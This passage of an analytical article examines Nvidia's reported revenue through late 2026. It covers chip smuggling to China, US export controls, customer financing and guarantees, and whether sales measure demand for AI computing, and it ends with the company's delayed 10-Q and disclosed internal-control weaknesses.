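SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. Kress said in August that Nvidia earns about $18 billion per gigawatt from Hopper systems and $25 billion from Blackwell. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would be worth $27 billion to $38 billion, or 4% to 6% of Nvidia's data-center revenue since the start of FY2024. That would be several times what Nvidia lost in unshipped H20 sales in the spring of 2025. This is a rough conversion of one firm's estimate, and smuggled servers may lack the networking included in Kress's figures.

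Nvidia would have booked most of the chips smuggled into China as sales to other customers, so smuggling puts revenue under the wrong country without inflating the total.

Other claims remain allegations. Senators questioned Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. House Democrats are seeking records to learn whether US officials mishandled an investigation into diversion through Singapore.

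Nvidia said in a filing on 4 December that it was re-evaluating certain shipments of "controlled products" in Taiwan for compliance with US rules, along with the effects on its accounts, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Outside counsel hired by the board is investigating whether anyone illegally diverted chips to China. Nvidia has not reported a violation. The review matters for the revenue figures because Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, and the filing does not give the number or value of the shipments under review.

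### What the results can show about the controls

Nvidia argues that the controls hurt American companies and help their Chinese rivals. On the May 2025 call, Huang said the controls had effectively closed a $50 billion market to US industry. In February 2026, Kress said Chinese competitors, which had raised new money through stock-market listings, were making progress and could disrupt the structure of the global industry. She wanted every developer, including those in China, to build on American hardware.

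The argument is that programmers who build on Nvidia's software tools have a reason to keep buying its chips, while those who switch to a Chinese supplier give that supplier revenue and practice. Chinese developers also influence sales outside China. In August Kress listed three Chinese models that anyone can download, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, among those that run on Nvidia hardware.

Supporters of the controls care less about who earns the money than about limiting China's access to advanced computing, which they see as a scarce input to military power. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, wanted the door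 to China "slammed shut".

China's behavior complicates Nvidia's argument against the controls. If the Chinese government discourages chip imports even when the US allows them, it may be determined to build a domestic chip industry whatever the US does. Alternatively, the controls may have caused that determination, because Chinese buyers learned that their supply could stop at any time. Nvidia's sales figures would look the same in either case.

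The supply shortage strengthens the case of those who support the controls, for now. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth in FY2028 and that Nvidia had supply for about 70%. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can usually sell a chip kept from China to another buyer, and making more H200s for China would take memory needed for newer products. The controls would cost Nvidia more if supply caught up. If China still accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-center sales, and everyone else bought as much as they did in the October 2026 quarter, China would add $27 billion to $36 billion a quarter. Nvidia could not have built that much extra this year, but losing those orders would hurt it badly in a slower market.

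Data-center revenue has grown more than sevenfold since the October 2023 rules, from $14.5 billion a quarter to $107.6 billion. This is good evidence that Nvidia could prosper without large reported sales to China, but almost no evidence about whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, because revenue would have grown in much the same way whether Chinese companies went without the chips or rented them in Malaysia. Finding out whether the controls slowed Chinese AI would require estimates of how much computing Chinese developers can use, including rented chips, smuggled chips and chips made in China.

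## How well do Nvidia's sales measure demand for AI computing?

Nvidia's revenue is a good record of how much companies are spending on its hardware. It is a weaker guide to how much computing they need, because buyers order equipment well before anyone uses it, and some pay partly with money Nvidia supplied.

### The case for treating sales as demand

On Nvidia's February 2026 call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether the largest cloud companies could keep raising their capital expenditure. Analysts already expected this spending to reach nearly $700 billion for the year, and it was reducing several companies' cash flow. Huang said he was confident their cash flow would grow, because in AI "compute is revenues". AI companies charge for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Producing tokens takes computing power, so a company that runs out of chips can't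 sell more tokens.

The argument shows that AI companies need computing to earn revenue, but not that the revenue will cover the cost of the computing, which was Arya's concern. Kress gave one example from an established business, saying that a better AI model had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. She didn't say what Meta had spent to get that result.

Rental prices are better evidence of demand than Nvidia's sales. Kress said on Nvidia's May call that the price of renting an H100, a Hopper chip launched in 2022, had risen 20% since the start of the year. The price of an A100, from the older Ampere generation, had risen nearly 15%. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as faster ones arrive, so these increases suggest that customers wanted more computing than they could get. In February she said that Hopper and much of Ampere were sold out in the cloud. If cloud companies had been buying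 chips they couldn't rent out, they would probably have cut prices, starting with the oldest.

But Kress named no source for the prices, and they cover less than five months. An AI lab spending its investors' money can bid up rents as easily as a profitable one. The prices are good evidence that computing was scarce in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that the people renting it will earn enough to keep paying.

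### What the largest buyers spend

Kress said in February that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for a little over half of data-center revenue. Analysts had raised their forecast of the five companies' 2026 capital expenditure by nearly $120 billion since the start of the year, to almost $700 billion. By May, analysts expected hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

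Only part of that money goes to Nvidia, since capital expenditure also covers land, buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue was about $152 billion in the first three quarters of FY2027, or 29% of $525 billion, which is three-quarters of the $700 billion. The percentage is rough because the two amounts cover slightly different months and may not cover exactly the same companies.

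The increase from $700 billion to $1 trillion is 43%, but Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in FY2028, which covers nearly the same months as 2027. If Hyperscale revenue grew only 43%, ACIE revenue would have to more than double for Nvidia to meet its forecast. Higher spending plans since May would narrow the gap. Otherwise, the forecast depends heavily on the smaller cloud companies and AI developers, some of which Nvidia helps to finance.

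The split between the two categories can also shift when Nvidia reclassifies a company. In its 10-Q for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed. This raised first-quarter Hyperscale revenue from the $38 billion Kress had given in May to $43.1 billion, and lowered ACIE revenue from $37 billion to $32.2 billion. On the new basis, ACIE grew 25% in the July quarter and Hyperscale 13%, so ACIE's share of data-center revenue rose from 43% to 45%. Comparing the July figures with the original May ones would wrongly suggest that Hyperscale grew faster.

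One company's reclassification therefore moved about $5 billion of quarterly revenue. The same 10-Q shows other signs of concentration, with one direct customer accounting for 16% of revenue in the July quarter and five owing 70% of the receivables. Some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for cloud companies, so these percentages don't show who will use the chips.

### From delivery to use

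Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers the equipment, often to a server manufacturer. Someone then has to assemble the racks, install them and connect the power. The customer decided to build the data center before the sale. A quarter's revenue therefore reflects past decisions based on expected demand, and those decisions could turn out to be wrong while sales are still rising.

Kress offered some evidence that customers were using what they bought. In February she said they had "deployed and consumed" nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell infrastructure. She later gave a figure of $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, which would make nine gigawatts worth $225 billion. But Nvidia's data-center revenue for FY2026, plus the $11 billion of Blackwell sales in the last quarter of FY2025, came to only $205 billion.

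Taken literally, these figures imply that there is no stockpile of unused Blackwell chips. But they can't all measure the same thing. Her gigawatt figure may include power for cooling and other equipment, or Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt may have risen during 2026. "Consumed" is also vague, because a customer can reserve and pay for a chip without using it much. Measuring use would require data on chip utilization or on what the final customers pay for AI services.

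### Output, prices and rival chips

As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia's revenue mainly measures how much its suppliers can produce. Revenue also depends on the prices Nvidia charges.

Kress put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for Hopper and $25 billion for Blackwell. At those rates, data-center revenue of $14.5 billion in the quarter to October 2023 would equal about 0.8 gigawatts of Hopper systems, and the $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 would equal about 4.3 gigawatts of Blackwell. Revenue rose more than sevenfold, while the power capacity of the equipment rose a little over fivefold. If Vera Rubin brings in more per gigawatt than Blackwell, capacity rose even less.

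Computing power grew much faster than either, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Kress cited tests by SemiAnalysis in which the latest Blackwell systems achieved up to 50 times Hopper's performance per watt. That is the best case, but even a tenfold improvement would turn a fivefold increase in power capacity into a fiftyfold increase in computing. A sevenfold rise in revenue could therefore overstate the growth in power capacity and greatly understate the growth in computing.

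Nvidia is also selling more of the networking equipment used with its chips. In the April 2026 quarter, its data-center networking revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, to $15 billion, while computing revenue rose 77%, to $60 billion. As a result, total data-center revenue grew 92%, faster than sales of the processors and systems that do the computing.

Nvidia's revenue understates total demand for AI computing because it largely excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which those companies design for themselves and which also train and run AI models. There are small overlaps, such as Nvidia's plan to let Amazon connect its own chips using Nvidia's NVLink technology.

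Changes in market share can also look like changes in demand. If an AI developer moves work from Google's chips to Nvidia's, Nvidia's revenue rises even though the developer needs no more computing than before. Kress said in May that Nvidia's share of the computing used for the most advanced AI was increasing, and that it had begun working more closely with Anthropic. If she was right, some of Nvidia's growth came from taking business from other chip designers.

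### How Nvidia finances its customers

Suppose Nvidia pays a dollar for new shares in an AI lab. The lab spends the dollar renting computers from a cloud company, the cloud company uses it to buy servers, and the server manufacturer uses it to buy Nvidia chips. Nvidia has its dollar back and reports a dollar of revenue. It also owns a stake in the lab, and the chips cost it only about 25 cents to make.

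In practice, some of the money goes on salaries, buildings and electricity, but some can return to Nvidia through spending on its chips. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a $10 billion investment in Anthropic, which rents Nvidia chips through several cloud companies.

Critics call this circular financing and argue that a sale is poor evidence of demand if the buyer could not have afforded it without the seller's money. The arrangement could also make a downturn worse, since Nvidia would own shares in the same companies that were buying less from it.

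According to Fortune (2026), Kress defended the investments in August by citing the business they create and the returns she expected on the shares, and said "our risk is limited". She said AI labs would contribute about a quarter of Nvidia's business the next year, and that Nvidia's systems could go to other customers if a lab changed its plans. A quarter of the revenue Nvidia now forecasts for FY2028 would be about $185 billion.

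That defense works well while chips are scarce, but it would work less well in a slump, when many customers might be trying to get rid of the same equipment. It also doesn't address demand, because an investment can earn Nvidia an excellent return and still make its revenue a worse measure of what customers would buy without Nvidia's money.

The 10-Q for the July quarter lists several kinds of support, in billions of dollars:

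| Type of support | Amount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in six months | 42.4 | Cash already spent |
| Further equity investments | 25 | Promised, with some conditions |
| AI cloud agreements | 36 | Future rent that Nvidia may owe |
| Data-center leases for others | 20 | Leases Nvidia expects to pass on |
| Guarantees | 108.5 | Most it could have to pay if customers default |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading, because they mix money already spent with payments that may never happen.

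The $42.4 billion is the easiest figure to compare with sales. It equals 24% of Nvidia's $177.8 billion revenue over the same six months. In the same period a year earlier, Nvidia bought only $1.2 billion of shares. If the recipients had immediately spent all of this money on Nvidia's chips in both periods, the remaining revenue would have grown about 51%, instead of the 96% Nvidia reported.

This overstates the direct effect, because Nvidia also invests in suppliers, and its customers spend money on other things. But an investment can help a company borrow, so a dollar from Nvidia might lead to more than a dollar of chip purchases. Outside money almost certainly paid for most of Nvidia's sales in those months. It is much less clear how much of the growth depended on Nvidia's own money, because the notes to the accounts divide revenue by region and type of business but don't show how much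 came from companies Nvidia finances.

In November, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) put Nvidia's maximum exposure from guarantees at $118 billion. The August 10-Q accounts for $108.5 billion of this, with $3.5 billion for smaller cloud companies' data-center leases and $105 billion for a site in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. The other $9.5 billion must come from newer guarantees or a different way of counting, and the overdue 10-Q should show which.

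If OpenAI defaults, the Ohio guarantee covers parts of its rent and power bills. The guarantee takes effect in stages as each of nine phases is finished, and Nvidia expects the first in FY2029. It then shrinks over each 20-year lease, and ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. In November Kress also said the guarantee depended on financing, land, power and computing purchases being under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

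In return, the site will use almost exclusively Nvidia equipment. At Blackwell's $25 billion per gigawatt, its planned 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $106 billion in sales, almost the same as the maximum guarantee. The first phase is years away, so the guarantee can have added little or nothing to revenue so far. But it will make future sales harder to interpret, because Nvidia will have helped to create the demand and kept rival chips out of the site.

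The cloud agreements have a more immediate effect. A cloud company buys Nvidia systems, and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from it. Nvidia's obligation shrinks if the cloud company rents that capacity to customers who will pay more, but if it can't find any, Nvidia pays. Nvidia therefore books the sale at the start but keeps some of the risk that nobody else wants the computing. Nvidia has also committed another $29 billion to cloud services for its own research, which reflects real use of computing, but by Nvidia itself.

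**Payment terms.** Nvidia also lets some customers with strong credit ratings take between 90 days and a year to pay for large data-center projects. This may help explain why receivables have grown faster than sales in recent quarters, but Nvidia doesn't say how much of its receivables are on these longer terms.

### The cryptocurrency case

In 2022, Nvidia settled an SEC case about cryptocurrency mining as a source of the growth in two of its quarterly reports from FY2018. The gaming revenue in those reports was real, but investors had no good way to tell that part of it depended on cryptocurrency prices.

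Shareholders are still suing Nvidia over what it told them about cryptocurrency mining. In March 2026 a federal court allowed the case to proceed as a class action for people who bought shares between August 2017 and November 2018. Nvidia has set aside no money for the case because it doesn't consider a loss probable.

Nvidia is much more open about its customer financing than it was about mining, and the August 10-Q gives amounts and terms for each type. But the financing could make demand similarly hard to measure, because customers who buy chips with money from AI investors may stop when that money runs out, just as the miners stopped when cryptocurrency prices fell. In its August results release, Nvidia (2026) argued that demand had broadened, saying that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that several were now growing at once. Broader demand would make Nvidia's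 sales less vulnerable to the failure of any one lab, but a general fall in AI investment would hit all the labs.

### The late 10-Q and the control weaknesses

On 4 December 2026, Nvidia told the SEC that it would miss that day's deadline for its October-quarter 10-Q. *Nvidia misses 10-Q deadline after finding 'material weaknesses' in controls* (Dina, 2026) reports that Kress signed the notice and that the rules allow Nvidia five extra days. Three days before the notice, Kress had told a conference that she still expected to file on time.

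The notice disclosed "material weaknesses" in Nvidia's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to catch errors before it publishes its accounts. Nvidia said that senior managers had failed to report their relationships as company policy required, and that staff had not passed earlier reports about a former executive to the right people. Nvidia warned that the failures "could result in a material misstatement" that nobody would prevent or detect in time (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*).

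Nvidia's audit committee also decided that investors should no longer rely on management's conclusion, in the last annual report, that these controls worked, or on the report about them by Nvidia's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), Nvidia also withdrew the conclusions about its disclosure procedures that management had given in the annual report and two quarterly filings.

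This differs from a restatement, in which a company corrects figures it has already published. Weak controls make errors more likely, but they don't prove that any occurred. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused a misstatement in its earlier financial statements. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said this appeared to remove "the bigger risk", according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026).

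However, Nvidia's board is investigating relationships that Huang and the company's former sales chief, Ajay Puri, had with people who worked at Megaspeed and the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer. Such ties could lead Nvidia to give a customer special terms, such as a promise to take back unsold goods, which would make a reported sale less firm. Nvidia has not reported any such terms, but it is reviewing the accounting for certain shipments in Taiwan as part of its export-control checks.

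The SEC has also opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to US media reports cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges.

In 2006 Nvidia reviewed its past stock-option grants, missed a 10-Q deadline during the review, and then restated its results for fiscal years 2004 to 2006. The errors were in the cost of paying employees with stock. Nvidia has not announced any correction to its revenue figures from the AI boom.
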